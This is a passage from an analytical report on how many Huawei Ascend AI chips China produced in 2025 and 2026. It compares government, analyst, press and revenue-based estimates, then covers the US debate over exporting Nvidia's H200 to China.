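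By October 2025, no known teardown had found a Chinese-made compute die in an Ascend, according to *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), a report from the Institute for Progress (IFP), another US think tank. IFP adds that forecasts of Chinese output therefore rest mostly on models of factory capacity. John Moolenaar (2025), chairman of the House Select Committee on China, went further in a December letter to Lutnick, doubting that China could make the 910C at scale, "or even at all".

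Moolenaar's doubt goes further than the teardowns justify. Huawei had good reason to use the TSMC dies first, since it had already paid for them and SMIC's were expensive to make. The samples also came from the first months of 910C production. They are strong evidence that Huawei had the stockpile and used it in its best chip, but they provide little evidence of what SMIC could have made if Huawei had needed more.

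### SMIC's capacity and yield

Early in 2025 SMIC was processing about 20,000 wafers a month on its 7-nanometre process, according to CSIS. It had enough lithography machines, which print the circuits, for 85,000 advanced wafers a month across its 14- and 7-nanometre plants. But it was short of the American tools that etch the wafers, deposit material on them and inspect them for faults. CSIS's sources said SMIC made up the shortage by buying tools from two other Chinese firms, SiEn and Pensun, and taking more from a Huawei plant in Dongguan. SiEn and Pensun had bought the tools legally by telling their American suppliers that they would make only less advanced chips. The deal closed in the first quarter of 2025, and SMIC then expected to reach 50,000 wafers a month by the end of the year.

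Patel and colleagues use slightly lower numbers, which they call conservative: 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. These cover all of SMIC's processes at 7 nanometres and below. They also expect Huawei's own factories to add to the total.

Estimates of SMIC's yield on Ascend dies vary much more widely. The next table shows how many 910Cs a year SMIC could support at each estimated yield if it gave the Ascend 10,000 wafers a month, half of its early-2025 output. The calculation assumes unlimited memory and uses CSIS's figure that 75 percent of 910Cs survive packaging.

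| Yield | Source of the estimate | Good dies per wafer | 910Cs a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Low end of the range in IFP | 4 | 180,000 |
| 20% | CSIS | 16 | 720,000 |
| about 30% | The bank Mizuho, quoted by Wccftech | 24 | 1.1 million |
| about 40% | Financial Times, February 2025 | 32 | 1.4 million |

CSIS's sources rejected the Financial Times figure of 40 percent and stood by 20 percent. CSIS suggests that the newspaper's sources may have counted dies that work at reduced speed, which few of Huawei's customers want. For comparison, about 41.5 percent of Nvidia's dies were free of defects when it moved its accelerators to TSMC's 7-nanometre process in 2020. It would have been impressive for SMIC to reach 40 percent on a die this large without TSMC's access to the best tools.

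The other big unknown is how much of its capacity SMIC gives to the Ascend. Phone processors are a better commercial use of a wafer because they are much smaller, and SMIC gets yields of 50 to 70 percent on them. Patel and colleagues say this is why Ascends had received a fairly low share of SMIC's capacity, and that the share could rise quickly. Huawei could cut back on its own phone chips, for example, since rival Chinese phone makers can still buy theirs from TSMC. They also believe that Huawei gets its switch chips and server processors from TSMC through shell companies, so SMIC has fewer other chips to make for Huawei.

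Patel and colleagues conclude that SMIC would no longer limit Ascend production by the end of 2025. They say a single-digit percentage of SMIC's capacity would be enough for more than a million dies. That is plausible for a full year, since 9 percent of 60,000 wafers a month gives a million good dies a year even at CSIS's 20 percent yield. They also say 20,000 wafers a month could produce "millions" of dies each month, which cannot be right because 20,000 wafers hold only 1.6 million dies before any defects. The claim is possible if the millions are per year, which is how 3DTested, a hardware news site, presents it.

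SMIC is also slow, taking about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a packaged Ascend, compared with about three for similar work at TSMC, according to JP Morgan estimates that Tom's Hardware reported in 2026. If SMIC was as slow in 2025, nearly all the SMIC-made chips finished that year came from wafers started by the end of April, before SMIC could have installed and tuned many of the extra tools. The 20,000 wafers a month that CSIS reported are therefore a better guide to 2025 output than the 45,000 that SemiAnalysis expected by December.

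### The memory stockpile

Huawei obtained most of its memory legally or nearly legally, because the United States gave months of warning before it cut off supplies. Bloomberg reported the planned controls in August 2024. The Commerce Department announced them on 2 December and gave companies until 31 December to comply. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung alone sent 11.4 million memory stacks to China, seven million of them in that last month. Samsung had failed to win much business from Western accelerator makers and had memory to sell. Its Chinese customers passed the stacks on to Huawei. Other suppliers bring the total to 13 million.

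CSIS's sources agree that Huawei built up a large stock of memory, mostly from Samsung, and describe it as enough for at least a year of production. But the 13 million figure comes from SemiAnalysis, and Epoch AI bases its own calculation on it. If it is wrong, both estimates of Huawei's output are probably wrong in the same direction. Some memory also reached China after the deadline, soldered loosely to cheap chips so that buyers could remove it.

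Patel and colleagues argue that this memory is what limits Huawei. They estimate that SMIC could have made enough dies in 2025 for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, but that Huawei could not finish them all without more memory. They also note that in that year's trade talks, Beijing asked Washington to relax its controls on memory but did not ask for access to TSMC or for lithography machines. This is some evidence for their view, although a government might also ask for what it thinks it is most likely to get.

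China makes plenty of ordinary memory. CXMT had capacity for about 250,000 wafers a month in 2025, but it had not yet installed the tools to convert ordinary production lines to HBM. HBM dies are stacked and joined by thousands of vertical connections drilled through them, and both steps need specialised equipment. Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to make only about two million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 910Cs at eight stacks each. The top of their range, 300,000 910Cs, would take 2.4 million stacks. Neither figure seems to allow for packages that fail, and losing a fifth of them would cut 250,000 to 200,000.

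SemiAnalysis also estimated that with unlimited memory, Huawei could make 1.175 million Ascends in 2025 and more than five million 910Cs in 2026. The 2025 figure is hard to reconcile with its estimate that SMIC could make dies for nearly 1.5 million. Reaching the 2026 figure would make SMIC more than a minor constraint. If a fifth of packages fail, five million 910Cs would require 12.5 million good dies. That is more than SMIC's entire 60,000 wafers a month could supply at a 20 percent yield, and over half of what they could supply at 40 percent. Memory may well have been the tightest limit, but without it, SMIC's die production would have limited output fairly soon.

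Epoch AI's accounting gives some reason to doubt that memory limited production in 2025. It allocates 80 percent of the 13 million stacks, or 10.4 million, to Huawei. It then subtracts 7.6 million stacks, including packaging losses, for the about 300,000 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs made in late 2024 and 2025. The remaining 2.8 million stacks would be enough for another 280,000 910Cs in 2026. If Huawei ended the year with that much memory, either something else limited production or Huawei was saving memory for later.

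Epoch AI's estimate differs from the table above mostly because of how many of 2024's chips each counts as using memory from the stockpile. The table counts all of them, while Epoch AI counts only those from late in the year. Over half of the memory stacks arrived in December 2024, too late for that year's chips, but the other six million came earlier, and Huawei could have used some of them immediately.

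### Whether the two figures conflict

If Kessler meant all the Ascends that Huawei would make in 2025, the estimate was too low by a factor of about four. Mizuho expected more than 700,000 units, Epoch AI later estimated 800,000, and the market research firm IDC counted 812,000 shipped. The CloudMatrix machines that Huawei had deployed by September would alone account for about 115,000 Ascend 910Cs, more than half of 200,000.

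The 200,000 figure could still be right if it covered only what China could make without TSMC's dies. If SMIC's yield was 20 percent and a quarter of packages failed, 200,000 910Cs would need about 2,800 wafers a month, or 14 percent of SMIC's early-2025 capacity. That fits the low share that Patel and colleagues say the Ascend was getting. At a yield of 5 percent, they would have needed more than half of SMIC's capacity. If the figure did exclude TSMC's dies, Huawei could ship 805,000 chips in a year when Chinese factories could have supplied dies for only 200,000, because most or all of the dies came from the stockpile.

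Kessler's words fit both readings. "Production capacity" suggests what factories can make. But Kessler also said that most or all of the chips would be delivered to Chinese companies, which sounds like a forecast of actual supply, and Huizenga's question gave him an opening to mention the stockpile. His department knew about the dies, because it was already investigating TSMC's sales to Sophgo. The estimate holds up only if it covered domestic production alone, but it would have been strange not to explain that at a hearing about how much computing power China had. Anyone who took 200,000 as the number of chips Chinese companies could buy from Huawei would have greatly underestimated the supply.

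Even if the 200,000 counts only domestic production, some disagreement remains. Patel and colleagues rejected that figure partly because they thought SMIC alone could make dies for well over a million Ascends in 2025, several times Kessler's ceiling. We can't tell from sales data who was right about SMIC, because TSMC's dies covered nearly all of the shipments. Finding SMIC dies in a teardown of Ascends from late 2025 would help, especially if the teardown covered enough chips to estimate the share with SMIC dies.

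Later analysis still seems to include the 200,000 figure. In October 2025, IFP reported five analysts' estimates of Huawei's 2025 output, ranging from 40,000 to 146,000 B300-equivalents, a unit based on Nvidia's flagship chip of that year. IFP counts a 910C as about a fifth of a B300, so the bottom of the range is 200,000 910Cs. The top, where the later counts of about 800,000 units fall, is SemiAnalysis's mix of 910Bs and 910Cs.

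### SemiAnalysis's forecasts for 2026

SemiAnalysis's forecast for 2025 was much better than its forecast for 2026. Patel and colleagues predicted that Huawei would be unable to make even a million Ascends in 2026 without more foreign memory, and that production would fall to about 300,000. Epoch AI estimates, from a model rather than a count, that Huawei will make 1.5 million. Output would have to be a fifth of that for SemiAnalysis's forecast to be right.

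Part of the forecast's error comes from the condition about foreign memory. Patel and colleagues expected the stockpile to run out by the end of 2025. Epoch AI believes the remaining memory, together with memory smuggled during 2025, was enough for about 430,000 more 910Cs in 2026. But it still expects Huawei to use up both the memory and the TSMC dies during 2026, which roughly agrees with SemiAnalysis's forecast that the dies would run out by about June.

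The forecast for Chinese-made memory was closer, and if anything too optimistic. SemiAnalysis expected two million stacks from CXMT, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 chips. Epoch AI estimates that CXMT and its smaller rival XMC will supply enough for about 240,000 950DTs, the version of Huawei's 2026 chip with fast memory. A 950DT needs only four stacks where a 910C needs eight, so that is about a million stacks, or 1.2 million with packaging losses. Epoch AI's estimate may also be too high. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume as late as 25 November 2026. Huawei was selling chips with what it called its own HBM, but had not said who made it.

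Prices also suggest that high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is still scarce. In September 2026 Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000) for a 950DT card, up 20 to 50 percent in two months, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026), which cites Reuters. Cambricon, another Chinese chipmaker, had raised the price of its next chip by 20 to 30 percent. Reuters' sources blamed the sharply rising cost of HBM.

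It is harder to say whether Patel and colleagues were right that SMIC would stop being a bottleneck. Epoch AI's estimate implies that Huawei needs more than two million compute dies for its 950s in 2026, and Epoch AI expects most of them to come from SMIC. But it calculates output from memory supply and assumes there are enough dies, so its estimate can't confirm their prediction. Moolenaar's letter cites a Wall Street Journal report from November 2025 that the Chinese government was rationing SMIC's capacity to put Huawei's orders first. If so, capacity was scarce, although other companies may have felt the shortage more than Huawei did.

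SemiAnalysis's biggest mistake was to dismiss slower memory. Patel and colleagues rejected the possibility that Huawei would use GDDR or LPDDR, the cheaper kinds found in graphics cards and phones, because they thought this memory was unsuitable for leading language models and large-scale inference. Six months later, Huawei released a chip of roughly this kind, the 950PR. It launched on 20 March 2026, for prefill and recommendation systems, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Debuts Atlas 350 on Ascend 950PR with In-house HBM*.

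Huawei describes the 950PR's memory as HBM of its own design. Epoch AI thinks it is closer to LPDDR, partly because a purported photograph of the chip shows the memory too far from the compute dies for HBM. The 950PR's memory is half as fast as the 910C's.

Patel and colleagues were right that such a chip would be poor at decode, but a data centre can run prefill on one set of chips and decode on another. Their report mentions this technique, called disaggregated serving, as one way Chinese companies had adapted to export controls. They don't seem to have considered that Huawei might design a chip for it.

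Epoch AI estimates that half of Huawei's output in 2026, or 750,000 chips, will be 950PRs. Each is equivalent to 0.51 of an H100, so together they account for about 380,000 of the year's estimated 880,000 H100-equivalents. Chips with HBM account for the other 500,000, slightly less than Huawei's total of 530,000 in 2025. On these estimates, Huawei's HBM-dependent production stops growing, as SemiAnalysis predicted, and all the growth comes from the 950PR, a kind of chip SemiAnalysis had ruled out.

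## Huawei's own production targets, as reported in the press

The Commerce Department and SemiAnalysis estimated Huawei's output from outside the company. Journalists have also published production targets, citing anonymous sources close to Huawei. These sources may know Huawei's real plans, but readers can't tell how much of a plan they have seen or why they are talking about it. Actual output may also differ from the targets.

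The first reported target for 2025 was close to Epoch AI's later estimate of 800,000 chips. In April of that year, the Wall Street Journal's sources expected Huawei to deliver more than 800,000 910Bs and 910Cs, according to TrendForce. Some figures that look like company targets are outside forecasts. The number in TechNode's *Huawei to ship 700,000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges* (2025), for example, comes from Vijay Rakesh, an analyst at Mizuho.

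### Bloomberg's dies and chips

In September 2025 Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output. The story, which Gulf News ran as *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*, also put the total for the whole Ascend line at up to one million dies in 2025 and up to 1.6 million in 2026.

The die totals imply many more chips than the headline figures. Of Bloomberg's million dies for 2025, 300,000 910Cs would use 600,000. If the other 400,000 went into one-die 910Bs, Huawei would make about 700,000 chips. Epoch AI's estimate is fairly close, at 800,000, but it believes that 600,000 of those were 910Cs, twice as many as Bloomberg's sources expected. At 0.4 H100-equivalents per die, Bloomberg's million dies come to 400,000 H100-equivalents, a quarter less than Epoch AI's 530,000.

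For 2026, Bloomberg's sources said Huawei wanted to make 600,000 910Cs and 100,000 units of a new chip with four dies. That is 700,000 chips, no more than in 2025, even though the number of dies would rise by 60 percent. The conversion used above gives a million chips instead, because it counts the 400,000 dies not used in 910Cs as one-die chips. The new four-die chips would use all of those dies.

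The 2026 numbers add up with nothing left over for packaging failures, so the totals probably cover only dies that end up in working chips. They also include dies Huawei already had in stock, so they do not measure what SMIC could make in a year. Bloomberg linked the four-die chip to the 950DT, but Epoch AI says the 950DT has two compute dies. Huawei may have changed its plans, or the sources may have counted the smaller dies that handle the chip's connections.

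Bloomberg also reported that Huawei had told customers it was ready to sell 200,000 910Cs in 2025 and was reserving about 100,000 more for its own cloud business and possibly some state-linked projects. Kessler gave the same number, 200,000, as the ceiling for the whole Ascend line. If the Commerce Department mistook this offer for Huawei's total output, its estimate would have left out the reserved chips and all the 910Bs. This is only a guess, and the match could easily be a coincidence.

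### The larger targets for 2026

Six months later, Reuters reported a much bigger plan. Two insiders said Huawei intended to ship about 750,000 950PR chips in 2026, according to RTHK's *Huawei ascends in chip stakes with giant orders* (2026). Huawei had sent samples to customers in January and expected full-scale shipments in the second half of the year. Bloomberg's sources had not mentioned the 950PR, although Huawei had announced it earlier in the month of Bloomberg's report.

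The Reuters figure is more credible than most targets because of when it was published. SMIC takes eight months to process a wafer, so any wafer started after April would be too late for 2026. Reuters published its story on 27 March, when most of the wafers for the year's 950PRs must already have been in production. People inside Huawei could have estimated output from those wafers, although a lower yield than expected could still have reduced it.

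The Wall Street Journal has also reported that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million Ascends of all types in 2026, according to Epoch AI, whose own median estimate is the same. This match is weaker evidence than two independent estimates would be, because half of Epoch AI's figure, the 950PRs, comes from Huawei's reported plan. The other half, the 910Cs and 950DTs, comes from Epoch AI's model of how much memory Huawei can get.

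| Reported by | What the target covers | Reported figure | Chips | Compute dies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall Street Journal, April 2025 | 910B and 910C, 2025 | more than 800,000 chips | 800,000 | 0.8 to 1.6 million |
| Bloomberg, September 2025 | All Ascends, 2025 | up to 1 million dies | about 700,000 | 1 million |
| Bloomberg, September 2025 | All Ascends, 2026 | up to 1.6 million dies | about 700,000 | 1.6 million |
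| Reuters, March 2026 | 950PR only, 2026 | 750,000 chips | 750,000 | 1.5 million |
| Wall Street Journal | All Ascends, 2026 | 1.5 million chips | 1.5 million | about 3 million |

The target for 2026 therefore roughly doubled between Bloomberg's report and the Wall Street Journal's, in both chips and dies. The increase in computing power is smaller. Bloomberg's 1.6 million dies would provide 640,000 H100-equivalents if they were all 910C dies, while Epoch AI's mix of 1.5 million chips provides 880,000, or 38 percent more. The larger plan needs only about a third more silicon, because the 950's dies are about 400 square millimetres and the 910C's are 665.

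### Checking the targets against revenue

Sales figures are another way to check these numbers. The Financial Times reported that Huawei's AI chip revenue was $7.5 billion in 2025 and that the company expected about $12 billion in 2026 (The Star, *Huawei expects AI chip revenue to jump at least 60% this year*, 2026). Huawei based the forecast on orders it had received by the spring, most of them for the 950PR.

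| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI chip revenue | $7.5 billion | about $12 billion |
| Chips (Epoch AI) | 800,000 | 1.5 million |
| Revenue per chip | $9,400 | $8,000 |
| H100-equivalents (Epoch AI) | 530,000 | 880,000 |
| Revenue per H100-equivalent | $14,200 | $13,600 |

Reuters' sources put the price of a 950PR card at about 50,000 yuan, and a version with faster memory at about 70,000. At seven yuan to the dollar, those prices are about $7,100 and $10,000. Huawei's average revenue per chip falls between them in both years. The match is even closer per unit of computing power. At $7,100, a 950PR costs about $14,000 per H100-equivalent, almost the same as Huawei's average revenue per H100-equivalent in either year.

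That agreement is partly luck, because a 910C uses scarce HBM and so should cost more per unit of computing power than a 950PR. If the 2025 chips cost twice as much by that measure, $7.5 billion would pay for only about 400,000 of them. The check is better at ruling out very low estimates. If Huawei had sold only 200,000 chips in 2025, each would have brought in $37,500, nearly the price of an Nvidia B300, which is about three times as fast as a 910C.

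Huawei's chip revenue may not include the chips it keeps for itself, in which case dividing revenue by price undercounts the chips it made. If it kept 100,000 in 2025, as Bloomberg's sources expected, it sold 700,000 of the 800,000 in Epoch AI's estimate, for an average of $10,700 each.

System sales have the opposite effect. Huawei sells many Ascends inside servers and larger machines, and if the $7.5 billion includes processors, switches and optical links, the chips earned less than that. The difference could be large. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, planned to spend more than 40 billion yuan ($5.6 billion) on Ascends in 2026 after buying almost none in 2025, according to TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly plans to purchase $5.6 billion worth of Huawei's Ascend* (2025). At 50,000 yuan each, that would buy 800,000 950PRs, more than Huawei planned to make for all its customers.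 ByteDance probably expected to buy complete systems or more expensive chips, and it may also have planned to buy more than Huawei could deliver.

Prices have also risen since the Financial Times report. By May 2026 the price of the 950PR had gone up about 20 percent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. The 950DT's price has risen far more. In September Huawei quoted over 250,000 yuan for it, more than three times the price Reuters' sources had given in March for the faster-memory version.

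Even at Epoch AI's assumed price of $20,000, the 320,000 950DTs in its 2026 estimate would bring in $6.4 billion. The 950PRs would add $5.4 billion at their original price, leaving only $0.2 billion of the $12 billion for 430,000 910Cs. Either Huawei will earn well over $12 billion or it will sell fewer than 1.5 million chips during the year. Higher revenue is quite possible, since Huawei could have taken many more orders after the spring. But the 950DT was due only in the last quarter, so some of its sales may count towards 2027.

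### How targets can mislead

Production targets are often too high. Managers set ambitious ones to push their staff and suppliers, and planners count on yields that the factory has not reached. Bloomberg's figures included Huawei's internal estimates of yield, so they could be wrong even if the sources repeated them accurately. The same sources dismissed as unrealistic other reports that Chinese companies would triple their total chip production in 2026.

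Huawei also has a commercial reason to make its supply look plentiful. It had struggled to persuade China's large private technology companies to buy many 910Cs, according to The Standard's *Huawei's new AI chip find favour with ByteDance, Alibaba*. Switching to Ascends takes a lot of software work, and customers are less likely to do that work if they doubt Huawei can deliver enough chips.

It is harder to guess what Huawei would want Washington to believe. A high target supports the argument that export controls have failed and that Nvidia might as well sell to China. But it could also lead US officials to tighten controls on chipmaking tools and memory, so Huawei might want to keep expectations low. Nobody has shown that Huawei planted any of these figures, and the people who spoke to reporters may have had their own motives.

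Secrecy tends to make the leaked figures too low, because someone who knows about one product may know little about the others. The 300,000 910Cs, for example, were less than half of Huawei's total for 2025. The two leaked targets for 2025 were close to or below Epoch AI's later estimate, so there is little reason to think that Huawei's sources routinely exaggerate. But two targets are a short record, and the estimate comes from a model rather than a count.

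### Huawei Connect, September 2026

At its annual conference on 17 September 2026, Huawei brought forward the release of its next chip, the Ascend 960, which a year earlier it had planned for late 2027. David Wang, one of the company's rotating chairmen, promised a 960DT in the first quarter of 2027 and a 960PR in the third, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). Peddie (2026) noted in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* that the DT version, which Huawei intends for training, would arrive three quarters early.

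Launching the 960 earlier would not necessarily give Huawei more total computing power. Its published plans are for the 960 to be twice as fast as the 950DT and to have twice as much memory. If fast memory remains scarce, Huawei would get about the same computing power from its memory supply whichever chip it made.

Wang also said Huawei had shipped more than 1,000 supernodes, its name for machines that link many Ascend chips, to over 370 customers. If all of them were 384-chip machines, they would hold about 384,000 chips, up from the 115,000 or so implied by Huawei's figure a year earlier. But Huawei sells supernodes in different sizes and Wang did not break the total down by model, so the number of chips could be well above or below 384,000.

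Peddie reported that Huawei admitted it could not keep up with demand. The company had recently raised the price of the 950DT by 60 percent and told customers that components were in short supply, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). DeepSeek alone plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs in a data centre in Inner Mongolia, half as many as Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

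Wang gave launch dates for 2027 but no production target. SMIC's reported expansion plans give some idea of the scale China is aiming for. According to Tom's Hardware, SMIC wants to increase its 7- and 5-nanometre capacity fivefold in two years, to 100,000 wafers a month, and Huawei is adding two dedicated factories of its own. Only part of that capacity would go to Ascends.

Later in September, Eric Xu, who had presented Huawei's roadmap the year before, said that Ascends were now outselling Nvidia's chips in China. His remarks appear in ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026), a Russian summary of an article in The Register. Xu said he was relying on data available to Huawei and that Nvidia's share was hard to measure. He also said that Huawei lacked the capacity to meet demand even in China, so it was supplying only a few customers abroad and had no plans for now to expand outside China.

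Xu's claim is plausible, but Huawei did not need to sell many chips for it to be true. Nvidia had only just begun shipping small batches of its H200 to China, and these made up less than 1 percent of its data-centre revenue in the quarter to July. That is under $1 billion, compared with an average of $3 billion a quarter in Huawei's $12 billion forecast for the year. Nvidia's sales in China had fallen so far since 2024, when it sold nearly a million H20s, that Huawei could have overtaken it there without increasing its own output.

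## The H200 export decision and the forecasts used to argue about it

On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 to approved customers in China with a 25 percent surcharge, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Wins Trump’s Approval to Sell H200 AI Chips in China* (2025). The H200 is more than six times as fast as the H20, which had been the best Nvidia chip that Chinese companies could legally import.

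Estimates of Huawei's output became part of the argument over H200 exports. If Huawei could soon make as many good chips as Chinese companies wanted, blocking the H200 would cost Nvidia sales and do little to slow Chinese AI. If Huawei couldn't, H200s would give China computing power it could not produce itself.

### "A few million" 910Cs

A day later, Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei’s AI Gains* (2025) reported, citing one person familiar with the deliberations, that Trump had decided the sale carried a lower security risk because Huawei already offered AI systems with comparable performance. Officials had also concluded that Huawei "would be capable in 2026 of producing a few million" 910Cs, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *White House U-turn on Nvidia H200 AI accelerator exports*. In June the Commerce Department had put the whole Ascend line at 200,000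 chips or fewer for 2025, so the government's estimate for Huawei had apparently grown at least tenfold in six months.

"A few million" is far too high a forecast for finished 910Cs. Three million would need 24 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory, or 30 million if a fifth of packages fail. That is about twice China's stockpile of foreign-made stacks. Huawei had already used most of that stockpile, and CXMT could add little in 2026. Epoch AI now expects Huawei to make 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, including 430,000 910Cs.

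The number makes more sense as an estimate of what Chinese factories could produce if memory were plentiful. Patel and colleagues thought Huawei could make over five million 910Cs in 2026 in that case. In ChinaTalk's *Dylan Breaks Huawei and Tariffs Right*, Patel also argued that SMIC could produce millions of Ascends even at a yield of 20 percent. The phrase "capable of producing" fits this reading. An official worried about the long run might reasonably care more about China's factories than about a memory shortage that could end.

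Another possibility is that someone counted dies instead of chips. The 1.5 million chips in Epoch AI's figure have two compute dies each, or three million in total, which would make "a few million" about right. Both explanations are guesses, since the government has not published the estimate or said how it reached it.

The officials were right that the June figure was too low, but they seem to have overcorrected. Even two million would be more than Epoch AI's estimate for all types of Ascend combined, and most of the chips in that estimate are the weaker 950s.

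Even if the officials were right, Huawei would produce only about a tenth as much computing power as Nvidia. Three million 910Cs would equal about 2.4 million H100s, and Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026.

### CloudMatrix 384 and the NVL72

The officials also based their case on a finding that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 performed as well as Nvidia's NVL72, a rack of Blackwell chips, according to Axios' *What to know about Nvidia's Chinese competitors* (2025). Nobody has said what test they used, but the published specifications support the finding. In Patel and colleagues' comparison, the CloudMatrix has almost twice the peak arithmetic speed of the NVL72, 3.6 times the memory and 2.1 times the memory bandwidth.

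Huawei's machine makes up for slower chips by using more than five times as many, 384 to Nvidia's 72. Each 910C is only about a third as fast as a Blackwell. The machine also draws 4.1 times as much power. Patel and colleagues don't think the extra power use matters much in China, which has plenty of electricity, and they consider Huawei's method of linking so many chips a generation ahead of Nvidia's.

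This comparison is useful to a company choosing between the two machines, because it shows that Huawei has a product that can do the same kind of work, at least when the software works. It is a poor guide to how much computing power China will have, because a country that needs five times as many chips for each machine can build far fewer machines from the same number of chips.

Three million 910Cs would fill about 7,800 CloudMatrix machines. Those machines would match the arithmetic speed of roughly 13,000 NVL72s, which contain 940,000 Blackwells. Nvidia sold about 2.3 million Blackwells in the first ten months of 2025.

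The comparison shouldn't have surprised the government either. Chris McGuire worked on chip policy at the National Security Council and the State Department. He said in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* that in 2024 and early 2025, he and his colleagues had assumed Chinese companies could link chips together with no loss of performance. They cared about how many racks China could fill. If the new officials started from the same assumption, a good result for the CloudMatrix gave them no reason to raise their estimate of China's total.

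### Nvidia's report to the government

Nvidia had been making a similar argument in private. In 2025, while lobbying to sell in China, it gave the administration a report that The Wire China obtained. Nvidia wrote that Huawei's stockpile and SMIC's growing capacity gave Huawei "the flexibility to satisfy global AI chip demand". It also warned that Huawei's production and sales would "soar" if Nvidia stayed shut out of China. Nvidia did not say when this would happen or mention that its own chips were faster.

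The report's numbers were less dramatic than its language. Nvidia estimated that Huawei had sold between 200,000 and 450,000 AI chips in 2024 and would sell a million in 2025. It expected SMIC to have made more than 700,000 910Cs by the end of 2026, when production would reach 50,000 a month. It also expected SMIC to be making several million of the older 910Bs by 2027.

Nvidia's estimates have held up fairly well so far. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made about 450,000 Ascend chips in 2024, the top of Nvidia's range, and 800,000 in 2025, a fifth below Nvidia's figure. Nvidia's forecast for 2025 was therefore much closer to Epoch AI's estimate than the Commerce Department's was.

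But Nvidia's numbers do not support the officials' "few million" either. Fifty thousand 910Cs a month is 600,000 a year, the same as Huawei's reported target for 2026. Nvidia's "several million" came a year later and referred to the 910B, which has half the computing power. There is no public evidence that officials took their number from this report, but if they did, they must have changed both the year and the chip.

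Nvidia cited CSIS, SemiAnalysis and Wall Street firms including Bernstein and Morgan Stanley rather than doing its own modelling, so its agreement with them is not independent confirmation. Nvidia may also have chosen the larger numbers available. According to Wccftech's *China’s Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions*, CSIS had concluded that Huawei could make as many as a million 910Cs, but that only 75 percent were surviving packaging, which leaves 750,000.

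The Wire China asked three people who support or closely study export controls about the report. Gregory Allen, an expert on the controls, said Nvidia was trying to scare policymakers. He accepted that Huawei was a threat, "but not in the way Nvidia is claiming", because a large number of weaker chips does not make a company competitive. He also thought Nvidia had damaged its credibility in Congress.

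Lennart Heim, now an independent researcher, objected to Nvidia's argument based on the TSMC stockpile, which Nvidia put at two to three million chips. He asked why Huawei would go to TSMC if it could make that many itself. He also called the number "tiny" compared with the more than 60 million 910C-equivalents that the United States would produce in 2025 and 2026.

Heim's figure of 60 million looks about right. AI chipmakers other than Huawei produced about 13 million H100-equivalents in 2025 and should produce at least 34 million in 2026. The two years total 47 million, which equals 60 million 910Cs at 0.79 of an H100 each. Heim could have drawn a sharper contrast, because TSMC made dies rather than finished chips, and each 910C uses two. Two to three million dies are enough for at most 1.5 million 910Cs, or 2.5 percent of his total.

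McGuire, now at the Council on Foreign Relations, replied that Huawei posed no competitive threat to Nvidia globally because its chips were worse and it couldn't make nearly enough of them. Nvidia declined to comment on the report, but its spokesperson said that leading Chinese AI models running well on Chinese hardware proved China could build competitive systems at scale.

### Moolenaar's request for the evidence

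Four days after Trump's announcement, Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China, sent Lutnick the letter in which he doubted whether China could make the 910C at scale. He quoted the "few million" estimate and the CloudMatrix comparison. He accepted that the CloudMatrix beat the NVL72 as a single machine, but pointed out that it used more than five times as many chips and argued that total computing power mattered more. He asked for a briefing on "the evidence and analysis underlying the H200 decision" by 15 January 2026.

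One of Moolenaar's arguments relied on a weak source. He wrote that Huawei had announced a 910D that was a step backward from the 910C, citing an article on the investment website AInvest. Huawei's published roadmap instead goes from the 910C to the 950. His argument still holds for the 950, which scores lower than the 910C on total processing performance, the measure used in US export rules.

The Commerce Department does not appear to have answered in public. On 14 January, a day before his deadline, Moolenaar wrote to Lutnick again, praising part of the new export rule and asking for a different briefing, on memory supplies (House Select Committee on China, 2026). He did not mention a reply to his first letter. On 12 January, other members of Congress had asked Lutnick what analysis the department had done before loosening the controls (Office of Rep. Amo, 2026).

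The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), sets out testing, security and supply conditions for H200 exports but does not mention Huawei or Chinese chip production. Jeffrey Kessler, who gave the 200,000 figure in his testimony, said only that controls should "evolve with changes in technology" and that selling the H200 would strengthen American technology, according to the Bureau.

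Michael Kratsios, the White House's technology adviser, came closest to a public defence. He told a House committee on 14 January that the H200 was a "suboptimal chip" and that Nvidia's best products would stay out of China, according to The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026). When a congressman worried that China might use H200s to design nuclear weapons, Kratsios said China already had chips that could do such work. That may well be true, but it concerns the quality of China's chips, not their number. Lutnick deferred to Trump when asked at a congressional hearing in February whether he trusted China to respect the limits on H200 use, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia must live with guardrails around its AI chip sales to China* (2026).

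### McGuire's scenarios

McGuire made the most detailed case against the officials' view in a paper published the same month as the decision. He used two scenarios for Huawei's output. In the median scenario, Huawei makes 400,000 chips in 2025, one million in 2026 and two million in 2027. In the high scenario, output is twice as high each year. In both, Huawei makes only 910Cs in 2025, equal numbers of 910Cs and 950s in 2026, and only 950s in 2027.

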